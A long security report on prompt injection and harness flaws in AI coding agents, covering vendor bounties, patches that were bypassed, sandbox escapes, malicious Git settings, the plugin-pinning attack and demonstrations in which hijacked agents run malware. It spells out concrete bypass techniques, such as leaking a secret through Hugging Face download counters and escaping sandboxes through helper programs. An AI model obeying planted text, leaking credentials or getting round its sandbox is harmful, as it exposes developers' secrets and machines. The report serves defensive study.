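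Copilot needed a person to assign it the issue. This slows an attacker down, since a maintainer may ignore the issue or give it to a human. It offers little protection once the maintainer decides the request is reasonable, because the maintainer can't see the dangerous part. Fendley and colleagues describe another way around human review, in which the attacker waits for a maintainer to approve harmless text and then edits it before the agent fetches it.

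Fendley and colleagues ran JAW on 112,568 workflow files from 55,684 active GitHub repositories and found 4,174 that an outsider could hijack. That is 3.7% of the files, but many of them presumably don't involve an agent, so the share among workflows with agents must be higher. One of the 4,174 used Anthropic's security reviewer in liam, a repository with about 4,800 stars, and that finding also earned the team a bounty.

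The search was fairly quick and inexpensive. JAW took an average of 52 seconds per workflow to work out whether a stranger could reach the agent. When one could, running the workflow to trace the text and test the tools took about eight more minutes and cost $0.62 in model use. JAW then finished 90% of the remaining cases within an hour.

Fendley and colleagues copied the workflows into private repositories and attacked the copies, using made-up secrets and their own runners. This avoided harm to real projects, but the copies may have lacked some of the originals' protections. The figure of 4,174 is therefore better evidence of how many projects had adopted a vulnerable design than of how many keys a stranger could have stolen.

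### What each vendor paid and how it replied

| | Anthropic: Claude Code Security Review | Google: Gemini CLI Action | GitHub: Copilot Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | October 2025 | Before 15 April 2026 | By March 2026 |
| First reply | Asked whether the attack could also take GitHub tokens | Accepted the report | Closed it as Informative, as a known issue |
| Severity | CVSS 9.3, raised to 9.4 in November 2025 | No score given | No score given; at first, no "significant security risk" |
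| Payment | $100, November 2025 | $1,337, before 15 April 2026 | $500, March 2026 |
| Fix | Blocked one command | Added warnings to the system prompt | None announced with the payment |
| Public notice by April 2026 | Warning in the README; no advisory or CVE | No advisory or CVE | No advisory or CVE |

The three payments add up to $1,937. The smallest came from Anthropic, which had rated the flaw near the top of the severity scale. The Next Web reports that Anthropic raised the score after Guan confirmed that the attack could steal GitHub tokens as well as the API key.

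Anthropic told Guan that the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". This may explain why the payment was only $100 despite the critical rating. A CVSS score does not depend on whether the vendor promised to stop that kind of attack, and Anthropic's reply suggests it had made no such promise for the action.

Google accepted the report and paid $1,337, according to Guan's post and SecurityWeek. The Next Web wrongly describes the payment as undisclosed. Guan quotes no explanation from Google.

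GitHub needed more persuading. It first told Guan that this was "a known issue that does not present a significant security risk" and that it couldn't reproduce it. Guan went back to Copilot's code and extracted the function that filters environment variables, along with the list of variables it removes. The list was good evidence that GitHub had meant to keep these credentials away from commands. The attack had defeated that protection, which made it harder to dismiss as expected behaviour.

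GitHub reopened the report and paid $500, but called the problem "a previously identified architectural limitation" and said it was exploring ways to restrict access further. It presented the money as thanks for a report that had "sparked some great internal discussions".

Guan largely agrees with GitHub about the cause. In ThreatCluster's copy of the post, Guan also calls the problem architectural, because the agent has to read strangers' text to do its job and holds secrets in the same environment. A stranger can still steal a token through a flaw that is a known consequence of the design. Guan and GitHub disagree about what follows from that, and Guan wants each agent to have only the tools and secrets its task requires, much as a company would limit a new employee's access.

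The first ratings are also hard to reconcile. Anthropic called the flaw critical, while GitHub saw no significant risk, even though the attack on Copilot leaked more credentials. That attack needed a maintainer to act, which lowers a CVSS score, but this alone would not explain the difference between the ratings.

### Did the vendors keep quiet?

The Next Web accuses all three companies of paying for the reports and then keeping quiet. None of them had issued an advisory or a CVE by April 2026, but the charge of keeping quiet is less fair to Anthropic, which had publicly changed both its code and its documentation.

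Anthropic blocked the command that Guan had used to list processes, as the action's repository shows. The documentation now warns that the action "is not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and tells maintainers to run it only on pull requests they trust. It also recommends a GitHub setting that requires a maintainer to approve outsiders' contributions before any workflow runs.

The warning is frank, and a maintainer who reads it before installing the action knows enough to avoid the attack. Following it also makes the action much less useful as a security reviewer, since code from strangers probably needs review the most. But Anthropic does not say in the warning that a researcher had already extracted credentials this way, or which versions lacked the change. An advisory would normally include both facts.

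The system card for Claude Opus 4.7 came too late to predict the leak. Anthropic published it on 16 April 2026, according to longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, a day after Guan's post and about five months after Anthropic paid for the report. VentureBeat's headline, which OODA Loop repeats, says one vendor's system card "predicted" the leak, and this is wrong if it means the Opus 4.7 card. The warning in the README was not a prediction either, because Anthropic updated that part of the documentation in response to Guan.

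The three original flaws seem to have received no advisory or CVE. In May, Fendley and colleagues listed bounties, acknowledgements and fixes, but no CVEs. Vendors can use the CVE system for prompt injection, since Anthropic assigned CVE-2026-54316 to a later prompt injection flaw in Claude Code, as eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* notes.

The missing notices matter most to projects that run old versions. Anthropic's example fetches the latest copy of the action from its main branch each time, so any project that copied the example got the fix automatically. Some projects pin the action to one commit, an exact snapshot of its code, to keep out malicious updates. They keep running the old code until someone edits the workflow file. Anthropic has published no numbered releases of the action, so these more cautious projects had no new version number to notice either and were the most likely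 to miss the fix.

Updating would have helped them only a little. Guan says that another common command can read the same information as the one Anthropic blocked. There is good reason to expect a bypass to work, but SecurityWeek reports that Guan did not attempt a full one after the change. A useful advisory would have had to tell maintainers to update, limit the action's tools, and keep the action away from strangers' pull requests.

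Old versions are less of a concern with Copilot, because GitHub supplies the agent and can presumably change it for everyone at once. Users still had reason to want a notice, because without one they might not know to look for earlier attacks. Guan advises them to check issues they have already assigned to Copilot for hidden comments. A maintainer who finds one may need to replace the project's credentials.

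Maintainers who followed security news had some warning. *AI Agents Create Critical Supply Chain Risk in GitHub Actions* (Underhill, 2025), dated 4 December, described PromptPwnd, the security company Aikido's name for the same general pattern. Aikido had found it in Google's own Gemini CLI repository, which Google fixed within four days. Aikido's earlier finding also limits how new Guan's work was. Guan claims only the first public demonstration of one pattern across three major vendors' agents, not the first demonstration that planted text could make an agent in a pipeline leak secrets.

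Neither news coverage nor private messages to each project can replace an advisory. Because many vulnerable workflows share the same few actions, Fendley and colleagues reported the flaws to the makers of those actions and, where applicable, to the projects using them. They allowed 45 days for repairs before publishing. By the time of their paper, they had received seven acknowledgements and seven fixes or mitigations. One fix to a shared action can protect many workflows, but only if the projects using it adopt the update.

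## Why did patched agents in build pipelines keep leaking secrets?

An update protects a project only if it closes every route from a stranger's text to the project's secrets. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, the researcher Elad Meged described stealing secrets through Anthropic's Claude Code Action, then doing it again after each of Anthropic's first two patches. Agents from Google and OpenAI had comparable flaws.

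Meged works for Novee Security, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. Witts (2026) reports in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that Meged tested each agent on its vendor's own repository in the default configuration, so no vendor could blame a customer's set-up. Novee has a commercial interest in alarming results, but the vendors' own assessments support Meged's findings. Mitchell (2026), in *Novee to reveal AI agent & Java flaws at Black Hat*, quotes Anthropic as saying that the exposure could affect "the runner's repository token and any workflow-injected secrets". Google warned of "supply chain compromises", in which an attacker who controls one project can reach everyone who installs its code.

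Most of these attacks began with prompt injection, but the demonstrations don't measure how often the models followed the injected instructions. Meged focused more on what the harness did next. In each case, one part of the software labelled something as safe, read-only or approved, and another part with more power relied on that label without checking what it covered.

### Claude Code: three patches in about three months

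Claude Code Action is a general-purpose agent, separate from the security reviewer that Comment and Control attacked. In agent mode, the project writes the prompt and chooses the tools. In tag mode, which Meged attacked, someone mentions Claude in an issue or comment, and Anthropic's defaults determine what Claude may do without approval.

Those defaults let Claude edit files and run a few commands in Git, the program that records a project's versions, including push, which sends finished changes to a server. Claude ran its commands through a shell, a program that interprets commands and gives some characters special meanings. An attacker can use those characters to attach a second command to a harmless one, so Anthropic ran 23 checks on each command's text to catch tricks like this.

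Meged searched Git's manual for another way to attack and found that the push command has an option to name the program that receives the changes. If the destination is a folder on the same machine, Git starts that program on the runner. The command contained none of the suspicious characters, so it passed the checks, and Git ran whatever program the attacker had named. By planting text in a single GitHub issue, Meged could take the GitHub token, the Anthropic API key and every other secret in the workflow.

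The checks had looked for ways to abuse the shell, but Git applies its own rules to whatever the shell passes on. GitHub had the opposite problem in Copilot CLI, its terminal agent, which classified some commands as read-only before running them. Bash, a common shell, fills in the values of variables before it runs a command, and some ways of writing a variable make Bash run another command in the process. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-23732* (2026) explains that an attacker could hide a command in such a variable and still have the whole line classified as read-only. A reliable validator would need to predict how the shell will interpret a command and what every permitted program will do with its options.

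Anthropic's first patch removed the push command and most other use of the shell. But Claude Code still ran more than 40 read-only commands from a built-in list without requiring approval. A read-only command can still open a file full of passwords, so a second list confined certain commands to the project folder, but it had only three entries. Claude Code therefore blocked the usual command for printing a file if the file was outside the project, but allowed another command that prints the same file with its lines in reverse order.

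According to Meged, Anthropic replied that this was outside its threat model and that it had never intended the folder restriction as a security barrier, but that it would be interested in a way to gain privileges or steal data. The unrestricted command could already read the secrets in the environment variables. To extract them, Meged used a reporting option in Anthropic's own action, which copied the result of every tool call to the job's summary page. Anthropic's second patch closed that output but did not stop the command from reading files.

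That left Meged with secrets the agent could read and no obvious way to get them out. Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages normally needs permission before visiting a site, but about 98 approved sites were exempt, mostly so that agents could look up documentation on their own. Hugging Face was one of them. The Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE explains in *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) that the approval covered every page on the site, including model repositories that an attacker controlled. The approval also overrode any limits a maintainer had placed on the agent's tools.

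The fetching tool couldn't upload a secret to Hugging Face, but it could raise a model's public download count, because Hugging Face counts each request for a model's configuration file as a download. Meged created 64 repositories, one for each character that might appear in the secret. Following the planted instructions, Claude fetched the file from the repository that matched the first character. Meged checked which count had gone up, then repeated the process for the next character. Each fetch revealed one character, so a 40-character token would take 40 fetches.

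Anthropic closed this channel in Claude Code 2.1.163. The second and third patches both followed the pattern Willison noticed, in which the vendor blocks the route for sending data out. This is a weak defense if the agent can still read the secret, because anything a stranger can observe, even a download counter, might be used to leak it. Other approved sites could pose the same problem if outsiders can publish pages there and see how many requests those pages get.

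Another fix limited what the agent could read. According to trackr.live's *One GitHub Issue, Production Credentials*, version 2.1.128 closed the gap that Microsoft (2026) had found in Claude's file-reading tool. Limiting what the agent can read is more valuable than blocking individual channels, because a secret that none of its tools can read can't leak through any of them.

### Gemini CLI: secrets in the parent process and settings from a stranger

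Google's Gemini CLI repository ran the agent on each new issue, and any GitHub user can open one. Because nobody was there to approve tool calls, the workflow used a mode that approves them all automatically. For safety, Google relied on hiding the secrets from the agent's commands and allowing only a few commands.

Gemini CLI removed the GitHub token and Gemini key from the environment of each command it ran, but, as in Comment and Control, a command could still read them from its parent process. Removing a secret this way protects it only if the operating system also stops the command from inspecting its parent, for example by giving the command a separate view of the running processes.

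The list of permitted commands didn't prevent this, even though it included only harmless ones, such as a command that prints a line of text. Google's advisory in the OSV database of open-source vulnerabilities, *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), reports that Gemini CLI ignored the list's detailed entries in automatic-approval mode. If a project permitted only that printing command, the agent could still run any command.

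An attacker with no special access could therefore open one issue, steal the pipeline's secrets and gain write access to the code of a project with more than 100,000 stars. Hackread's *Google Fixes CVSS 10 Gemini CLI Vulnerability Enabling GitHub Issue-Based RCE* reports that researchers at Pillar Security also found a way to take over the repository.

Gemini CLI had another flaw, which didn't depend on the model following injected instructions. On a developer's own machine, Gemini CLI prompted the user to decide whether to trust a project folder before it loaded the folder's settings. In headless mode, with no user present, it trusted the folder automatically. SecurityWeek's *Critical Gemini CLI Flaw Enabled Host Code Execution, Supply Chain Attacks* reports that the tool then loaded any agent configuration it found there.

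A stranger could put a malicious settings file in a pull request. When the pipeline opened the pull request for review, Gemini CLI read the file and used its contents in the command that launches the sandbox. The attacker's code ran on the host machine before the sandbox existed and before the model received any input. A model more resistant to prompt injection would not have stopped this exploit, which Novee calls deterministic.

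Tenable found much the same mistake in Claude Code Action. *Anthropic Claude Code Action Runner Arbitrary Code Execution via Malicious MCP Server* (2026) reports that the action worked inside a copy of the stranger's branch and automatically accepted any MCP servers the branch defined. If an authorised user asked Claude to look at the pull request, the action started the attacker's server and ran its commands. Tenable rated the flaw Medium, perhaps because an authorised user had to start the agent.

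Since version 0.39.1, Gemini CLI in headless mode loads a folder's settings only if the maintainer has explicitly marked the folder as trusted, and the list of permitted commands also applies in automatic-approval mode. Google knew these changes would break existing workflows and warned that some might fail without an error message.

The new rule depends on maintainers choosing carefully. Google tells them to set a variable that marks the folder as trusted, but those who handle strangers' contributions should first follow its guidance on hardening the workflow. A maintainer who skips that guidance and sets the variable to get a broken pipeline running again will probably bring back much of the original risk.

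Neither change moves the secrets out of the parent process, where Fendley and colleagues had reached them using only permitted commands. A project that permits commands that print or search files may still be exposed, even though Gemini CLI now correctly enforces the project's list of permitted commands.

### Codex: one agent writes the next agent's instructions

OpenAI's repository used two Codex agents in one job to classify and label new issues. The first agent read the issue text, which came from a stranger, and proposed a classification. It had no GitHub token, so an attacker who took control of it seemed to gain little. An ordinary program then checked that the classification was valid. The second agent, which held a token, applied the label only after this check.

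This design is close to what security engineers often recommend, but both agents worked in the same folder, and the first could write files there. Planted text in an issue could make the first agent create or change AGENTS.md, the instruction file that Codex loads whenever it starts. The classification could still be valid, so the program let the job continue. The second agent, which had access to the token, then loaded the attacker's instructions as trusted guidance.

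In the GitInject tests, a malicious instruction file arrived in an outsider's pull request. A harness could defend against that by loading instruction files only from the project's main branch. In OpenAI's case, checking who submitted the file wouldn't have helped, because OpenAI's own agent wrote it during the job.

OpenAI split the work into two jobs, each with its own fresh copy of the project, so files no longer pass between agents. It also made the sandbox read-only and added AGENTS.md to the files the workflow protects. eSecurity Planet reports that OpenAI now documents AGENTS.md as an untrusted input. These changes repaired OpenAI's own workflow. The researchers warned that other organisations may still be vulnerable if they run several agents in one shared folder, and they will have to separate the stages themselves.

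Checks on who can start an agent can fail in a similar way. GMO Flatt Security found that Claude Code Action's tag mode checked with GitHub whether a human account had triggered the run, but agent mode did not. Without that check, an attacker could start agent-mode workflows with their own text. The workflows at risk included the one Anthropic used to sort issues in its Claude Code repository.

Claude Code Action is supposed to ignore text that arrives after a maintainer approves a run, but another flaw let such text reach an agent that could change the code. CodeAnt AI's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* explains that the action could take its cut-off time from an event caused by a different user with fewer rights. The attacker apparently needed a triage role, which lets someone manage issues but not edit the project. Anthropic accepted the report and rated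 the flaw High, at 7.5.

### Which flaws do the public records cover?

The table lists the public record for each of the main flaws. Several of these records cover less than the news reports suggest.

| Flaw | Public record | CVSS score | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: data sent through Hugging Face's download counters | CVE-2026-54316 | 9.1 (version 3.1) or 6.0 (version 4.0) | Claude Code 2.1.163 |
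| Gemini CLI: settings loaded from an untrusted folder | Google's advisory and CVE-2026-12537 | 10.0 | Gemini CLI 0.39.1; GitHub action 0.1.22 |
| Gemini CLI: list of permitted commands ignored | Google's advisory | 10.0, shared with the settings flaw | Gemini CLI 0.39.1; GitHub action 0.1.22 |
| Codex: instructions written by one agent for another | OpenAI's documentation | No score given | Changes to OpenAI's own workflow |
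| Copilot CLI: commands hidden in variables | CVE-2026-29783 | 7.8 | Copilot CLI 0.0.423 |

Google's advisory, published on 24 April 2026, gives a single maximum score of 10.0 to the settings flaw and the ignored list of commands together. Other accounts differ on which flaw earned the score. Witts gives it to the theft of secrets from the parent process, and eSecurity Planet likewise links it to the bypass of command restrictions. Mitchell gives it to the settings flaw, which Meged was due to present separately at DEF CON, another security conference.

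The Hacker News (2026) noted in April that the flaw had no CVE, and Google published one on 24 June. The official record, MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026), links to the advisory that covers both flaws but describes only an attack through a malicious settings file, so CVE-2026-12537 is best understood as the identifier for the settings flaw. The credits fit this reading. The advisory credits Meged and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security, whose attack came through an issue, while the CVE credits Meged and Devansh Batham.

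A security scanner should still catch both problems, since the same versions fixed them. The omission matters more to someone who reads the CVE to decide how urgent it is. A maintainer whose agent only sorts issues and never opens a stranger's pull request could reasonably conclude that the settings flaw doesn't apply, but the ignored list of commands would still leave the project exposed.

The scores are an unreliable guide to urgency too. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) gives the Gemini flaw 10.0 under version 4.0 of CVSS and 7.8 under version 3. The change of version can't fully explain the gap, because Google's advisory also gave 10.0 under version 3.1. The Hugging Face flaw scores higher under the older version. Wiz's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) lists 9.1 (Critical) under version 3.1 and 6.0 (Medium) under version 4.0. A company that rushes only critical fixes might treat either flaw as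 urgent or routine, depending on which score its software displays.

Anthropic's CVE also leaves out most of Meged's findings. MITRE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) describes the Hugging Face channel but not the push command or the reversed file. Witts reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have patched all the vulnerabilities Meged presented. On the day the Gemini settings flaw's CVE appeared, the American cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation of the flaw.

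The records don't show what the vendors paid. Google's advisory credits the researchers through the company's Vulnerability Rewards Program, and Novee reported the Hugging Face flaw to Anthropic through HackerOne.

### Why blocking single commands fails

When a vendor blocks one dangerous command, an attacker only has to find another that does the same job. Linux has many ways to print a file or list the running processes, and a programming language on the runner adds many more. Anthropic had earlier blocked the command Guan used in Comment and Control but left a common alternative available. According to trackr.live, the researcher RyotaK of GMO Flatt Security reported about 50 ways around Claude Code's permission and command controls.

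A list of permitted commands fails more safely than a list of blocked ones. If the vendor forgets to permit a command, a job fails and a maintainer complains, whereas nobody may notice a command the vendor forgot to block until an attacker uses it. New commands also stay forbidden until someone adds them.

Yet several of the lists in Meged's research specified what was permitted, and they failed too. Some entries were far too broad. To let Claude send changes to the project's repository, Anthropic permitted Git's push command with all its options. It also permitted every page on Hugging Face so that Claude could read documentation. The reversing command was correctly labeled read-only, since it left files unchanged, but the label did not cover which files the command could open.

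Git is particularly hard to permit safely, because a project's Git settings can name other programs for Git to run. In September, The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reported eight flaws of this kind across seven coding agents, four of them still unpatched.

Permitting a specific operation is safer than permitting a whole program. For instance, if an agent needs to label issues, the harness can offer a tool that accepts one of five labels and applies it to the current issue. The model chooses the label, and ordinary code does everything else. An attacker who controls the model can then apply the wrong label, but can't use the tool to read files.

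Pigweed, an open-source collection of software for small devices, takes roughly this approach with Claude Code Action. Its workflow file has the comment "Deliberately NO Bash in the tool allowlist". The maintainers reason that someone can call Claude on a pull request from a fork, and a build command could then run the fork's code in a job that holds a login secret and a token that can write to the repository. Claude can still edit files, and the action commits the changes, so Claude doesn't need Git commands. A real drawback is that Claude can't build the project or run its tests in that job.

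Even a short list works only if the harness checks it every time any tool runs. Gemini CLI did not apply its list in the one mode that ran without human supervision. Claude Code did not apply its list to approved websites, so until version 2.1.163 an agent could fetch pages from Hugging Face even if the maintainer had left web access off the list. Meged advises anyone installing an agent to "read the defaults, not the documentation".

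## How do planted instructions take over a developer's own machine?

An agent in an editor or terminal runs on the developer's own computer, unlike an agent in a build pipeline. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) lists what an attacker might find there: source code, keys for logging in to servers, cloud tokens, open browser sessions and the right to publish software packages.

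The developer is present and can refuse a harmful action. Many recent attacks get around this by dividing the work between two programs. The agent does something it is allowed to do without asking, such as saving a file in the project folder. Another program on the machine then reads the file and carries out the harmful action.

### Old editor features and new authors

In December 2025 the security researcher Ari Marzouk published IDEsaster, a study of agents that work inside integrated development environments (IDEs), which are code editors with built-in tools for running and testing code. Marzouk reported more than 30 flaws, 24 of which received CVEs, and found at least one in every product tested, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Claude Code, JetBrains' Junie and the Zed editor.

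In each attack, text planted in a file such as a README or a rule file takes over the model. The model then uses a tool the harness permits, and the result triggers a feature the editor has had for years. These features were fairly safe while a human wrote the project's files and settings, so the makers of coding agents had mostly left them out of their threat models.

One of Marzouk's chains steals data. The agent reads a private file, then saves a new file in JSON, a common data format. A JSON file can include the web address of a schema, which describes what the file should contain. Many editors fetch the schema automatically to check the file for mistakes. The attacker has the agent write the private data into an address on the attacker's server, so the editor sends the data there when it requests the schema.

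Here the editor makes the network request rather than the agent, so a rule that keeps the agent from visiting unapproved sites has no effect. Marzouk found that just previewing the edit could also trigger the request, in which case a developer who read the proposed change and refused it would be too late to stop the request.

Another chain runs the attacker's code by changing an editor setting. Editors let each project choose some of its helper programs, and one setting in Visual Studio Code specifies the program that checks PHP code for errors. The agent puts the attacker's code into a script that the operating system already allows to run, then changes the setting to that script. When a PHP file opens, the editor runs the script with the developer's privileges. The agent only has to edit files inside the project, which many agents do without an approval prompt.

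The number of CVEs partly reflects how vendors assign them. Each product normally gets its own identifier, so one chain that works in three products can add three to the total. The counts also don't show how often a model would obey the planted text, since Marzouk assumes that an attacker can eventually make it do so. The finding that every tested product had a flaw is more informative, because it suggests that the vendors shared a design assumption rather than making unrelated mistakes.

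Cursor and Roo Code, an open-source agent, received CVEs for both chains, while Anthropic responded with a security warning for Claude Code. A vendor can also require approval whenever the agent edits a settings file, but the vendor must then know which files count as settings, and a developer's machine has many of them.

### Seven ways out of a sandbox

A sandbox is meant to contain an agent even after planted text has taken it over. It typically lets the agent write anywhere in the project folder and protects the rest of the machine. In July 2026, Cohen and colleagues at Pillar Security described seven ways around this arrangement in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity, Google's newer coding agent.

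The clearest example involves Python in Cursor. A Python project folder often contains its own copy of the interpreter, the program that runs Python code, and the sandbox let the agent change that copy. Cursor's Python extension runs outside the sandbox and searches for interpreters to offer the developer. During this search it ran the altered copy, which let the attacker's code escape the sandbox.

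The agent had followed every rule the sandbox enforced. Cohen and colleagues argue that a sandbox has to account for what the agent can run, which files it can write, and what other software later does with those files. Most sandboxes deal with the first two. The table lists all seven escapes and the outcomes Pillar reported in July.

| Product | What the agent did | What carried out the harmful action | Outcome |
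|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Changed the project's Python interpreter | Cursor's Python extension | Fixed, with an advisory |
| Cursor | Wrote Git settings in an unprotected folder | Cursor's Git extension | Fixed in 3.0.0, CVE pending |
| Cursor | Wrote a hook, a command that runs automatically at a set moment | Software that runs hooks outside the sandbox | Fixed in 3.0.0, with CVE-2026-48124 and an advisory |
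| Codex CLI | Ran a Git command on the "safe" list | Git, through options with side effects | Fixed in 0.95.0, with a high-severity bounty; CVE pending |
| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | Contacted Docker, a program that runs software in containers | Docker's background service | Fixed, with an advisory |
| Antigravity | Wrote a task file for the editor | The editor's task runner | Downgraded by Google |
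| Antigravity | Used features of macOS that the sandbox hadn't blocked | macOS | Downgraded by Google |

The second Cursor escape shows why it is hard to protect settings files by name. Cursor's sandbox had rules for the folder where Git normally keeps a project's settings, but Git also lets a project keep them in a folder with a different name and leave a pointer to it. The agent used such a folder, so the rules didn't apply, and Cursor's Git extension ran a program named in the settings.

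The Docker escape went through Docker's background service and didn't depend on a file. The service has broad access to the machine, and the sandbox allowed the agent to send it requests. The agent could therefore use Docker to do things that the sandbox prevented it from doing directly.

Google downgraded both Antigravity reports because it considered the flaws hard to exploit. An attacker would have to trick the user, or the user would have to trust a repository containing planted instructions. These conditions do limit attackers, and all seven escapes are less useful if the model ignores planted text. But they are a weak reason to discount a sandbox escape, because the sandbox is meant to protect the user when the model obeys that text. Developers also routinely open unfamiliar repositories. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking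 them* reports that three vendors issued patches, while Google "downgraded its two and moved on".

Pillar sells software that monitors this kind of handoff between an agent and other programs, so it has an interest in presenting the problem as widespread. But the fixes and the high-severity bounty show that vendors took most of the reports seriously. Running the helper programs under the same restrictions as the agent would probably have stopped the four escapes that relied on an extension, a hook or a task. Vendors can't easily do this for everything, because extensions often legitimately need broad access.

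### Commands that run before the first prompt

The Git setting behind the second Cursor escape also caused problems in agents that had received no instructions. To save time on large projects, Git lets a project specify a program that reports which files have changed, and Git runs that program whenever it checks the project's status. Many agents run this check in the background as they start, to find out which version of the code they are working on.

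Manifold Security published the resulting attack in September 2026 and called it GitSpawn. It covers the eight Git flaws in seven agents mentioned earlier. According to The Hacker News, the attacker's program ran outside the sandbox and without an approval prompt. On Claude Code and Hermes Agent, it ran before the developer agreed to trust the folder. On Qwen Code, it ran before the developer logged in, and on Grok Build, it ran at the first keystroke.

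Git doesn't copy these settings when someone clones a repository, the usual way of downloading one. This is a serious obstacle for the attacker, because the developer has to receive the whole folder in some other form, such as a shared archive, a synced drive or a USB stick. Pillar's Cursor escape avoided this obstacle because the agent wrote the settings itself, so planted text in an ordinary clone could in principle have started that attack.

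Fixed flaws can also return. The security company Sonar found that Claude Code 2.0.34, released in November 2025, no longer checked Git's status before the developer approved the folder. Manifold found that version 2.1.193, released the following June, was checking it before approval again. Anthropic had closed that route by version 2.1.196, but Manifold could still run code through one of Claude Code's review commands in version 2.1.252.

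Conventional editors had a similar problem years earlier. Visual Studio Code and JetBrains' editors both had flaws that bypassed their trust dialogs, with CVEs from 2021 and 2022. Some makers of coding agents were slow to fix theirs. Goose and Cursor had fixes when Manifold published, but Hermes Agent, Qwen Code and Grok Build were still vulnerable the day before. OpenAI published three CVEs for the same type of flaw in Codex and credited three unrelated research groups, which suggests that the flaw wasn't especially hard to find.

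### Plugin4Shell: reviewed code that never arrived

A similar lack of checking affected plugins, which add commands, connections or instructions to an agent. A plugin has the same access as the agent, so a malicious one can do anything the developer can do. Developers usually find plugins in a marketplace, a catalogue that often points to plugin authors' own Git repositories.

A plugin's author could submit harmless code for review and replace it later. To prevent this, a marketplace can pin the plugin to the reviewed commit, which is identified by a 40-character hash of its contents. AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell* showed in September 2026 that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the pinned commit but didn't check that they had received it.

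The attacker needs control of the plugin's repository. Git allows a branch to have a name that looks exactly like a commit's hash. The attacker gives a branch the same name as the pinned commit, fills it with malicious code and makes it the repository's default. Constantin (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell* that when a name matches both a branch and a commit, Git silently uses the branch. The agent then installs the attacker's code but reports that it has installed the pinned version. Gemini CLI fetched plugins slightly differently, but a branch with another special name had the same effect.

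Constantin says the fix takes one line of code. After Git finishes, the harness compares the commit it actually has with the one the marketplace pinned, and stops if they differ.

AIR Security calls the attack "zero-click", which is accurate only after someone has installed the plugin. From then on, automatic updates can deliver the malicious code without any action by the user, and Claude Code and Codex have them on by default. *Plugin4Shell* (Sakis, 2026) describes the sequence. An author submits an honest plugin, which passes review. The author later publishes a harmless update, and the marketplace pins the new commit. The author then creates the misleading branch, and the next automatic update installs the malicious code on users' machines. Reviewers cannot catch it, because the code they approved is still in the repository.

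This attack works just as well against a model that resists every prompt injection, because the harness downloads and installs the plugin. The agent as a whole still used its tools unsafely, because the harness ran Git, treated the absence of an error as proof that it had the right code, and gave that code the agent's access to files, commands and credentials. A plugin can also include instructions for the model, so an attacker could use the same swap to deliver planted text that the harness treats as trusted.

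The number of people at risk is much less certain. AIR wrote of "millions of agents", but GitHub rejects branch names that look like commit hashes, so the main version of the attack works only on plugins hosted elsewhere, such as on Bitbucket or a company's own Git server. A marketplace could protect its users from it by accepting only plugins hosted on GitHub, but this wouldn't stop the version that affects Gemini CLI.

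Gaining control of a repository may be the easier part of the attack. In earlier research, AIR took over the repositories behind 925 skills, which are packaged instructions for agents, and counted 134,000 agents that used them. Both figures are AIR's own, and the company sells a vetted marketplace whose customers it says were not affected by Plugin4Shell. Sakis, citing The Register, found no known attack using the flaw as of 21 September.

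AIR reported the flaw to all four vendors in June. Anthropic fixed it that month in Claude Code 2.1.179, but Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) found no mention of the fix in the release notes, which covered things like scrolling and dropped connections. OpenAI fixed Codex in version 0.146.0, and its list of changes included a short line about verifying plugins. Google told AIR in August that it would not patch Gemini CLI, because it was retiring the product.

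Copilot had no reported fix by late September. GitHub pointed out that its site blocks the misleading branch names, but Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts, which that block doesn't cover. Digital Matters notes that GitHub's reference for Copilot CLI described a pinned plugin as immune to branch changes. A company that relied on that description might have seen no reason to check where its plugins came from.

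### A fake error report and a clean repository

In other attacks, the agent runs the attacker's program itself because it treats this as part of its task. The text that leads it to do this may come from a service the developer trusts.

Sentry, for example, collects error reports from running applications. Developers can connect it to a coding agent so that the agent can read about an error and fix the cause. But web applications send reports from visitors' browsers, so an outsider can often submit a fake one. The security company Tenet used fake Sentry errors for an attack it called agentjacking. In June 2026 Tenet's Ron Bobrov, Barak Sternberg and Nevo Poran reported that one fake bug report had hijacked an agent at a company worth $250 billion, followed by more than 100 others. The AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, cites the attack as a demonstration of how to steal authorisation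 keys.

The developer does nothing unusual in such an attack, since developers connect the agent to Sentry to look into errors. The model gets the error report by calling a tool, and the report comes from a service the developer chose, but neither fact shows who wrote the error message.

Inspecting a repository before giving it to an agent may not be enough either. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) describes an attack that 0DIN, Mozilla's AI bug bounty programme, demonstrated against Claude Code. A repository that looked clean exposed the agent to prompt injection and could lead to a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine that lets an attacker run commands on it. This would also put the developer's credentials at risk.

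A single patch is unlikely to close either route, because the agent has to read error reports and unfamiliar code to be useful.

### Friendly Fire: a security review that runs the malware

AI Now's demonstration, Friendly Fire, shows that planted text hardly needs to look like an attack. It targeted developers who take the sensible precaution of asking an agent to check a stranger's code for security problems.

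The researchers started with a copy of geopy, an open-source Python library that looks up geographical locations. They added a short passage to the README recommending that people run a security-checking script before proposing a change. The script mentioned several well-known checking tools but also started a malicious program. The README contained no order to the agent and read like the advice many projects give their contributors.

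Claude Code often examines a program before running it, so the researchers disguised the malicious program. They added the source code of a harmless checking tool with the same name and copied some of its text into the malicious program. An agent that compared the two would find matching text and might conclude that the program was compiled from that source code.

The user then asked the agent to run security tests on the folder. Claude Code was in auto mode, and Codex was in its equivalent, auto-review, so a classifier determined which actions needed the user's approval. The researchers used no plugins, extra services or special settings. In their demonstrations, the agent read the README, examined the script and the program, judged them safe, and ran the malware without asking the user.

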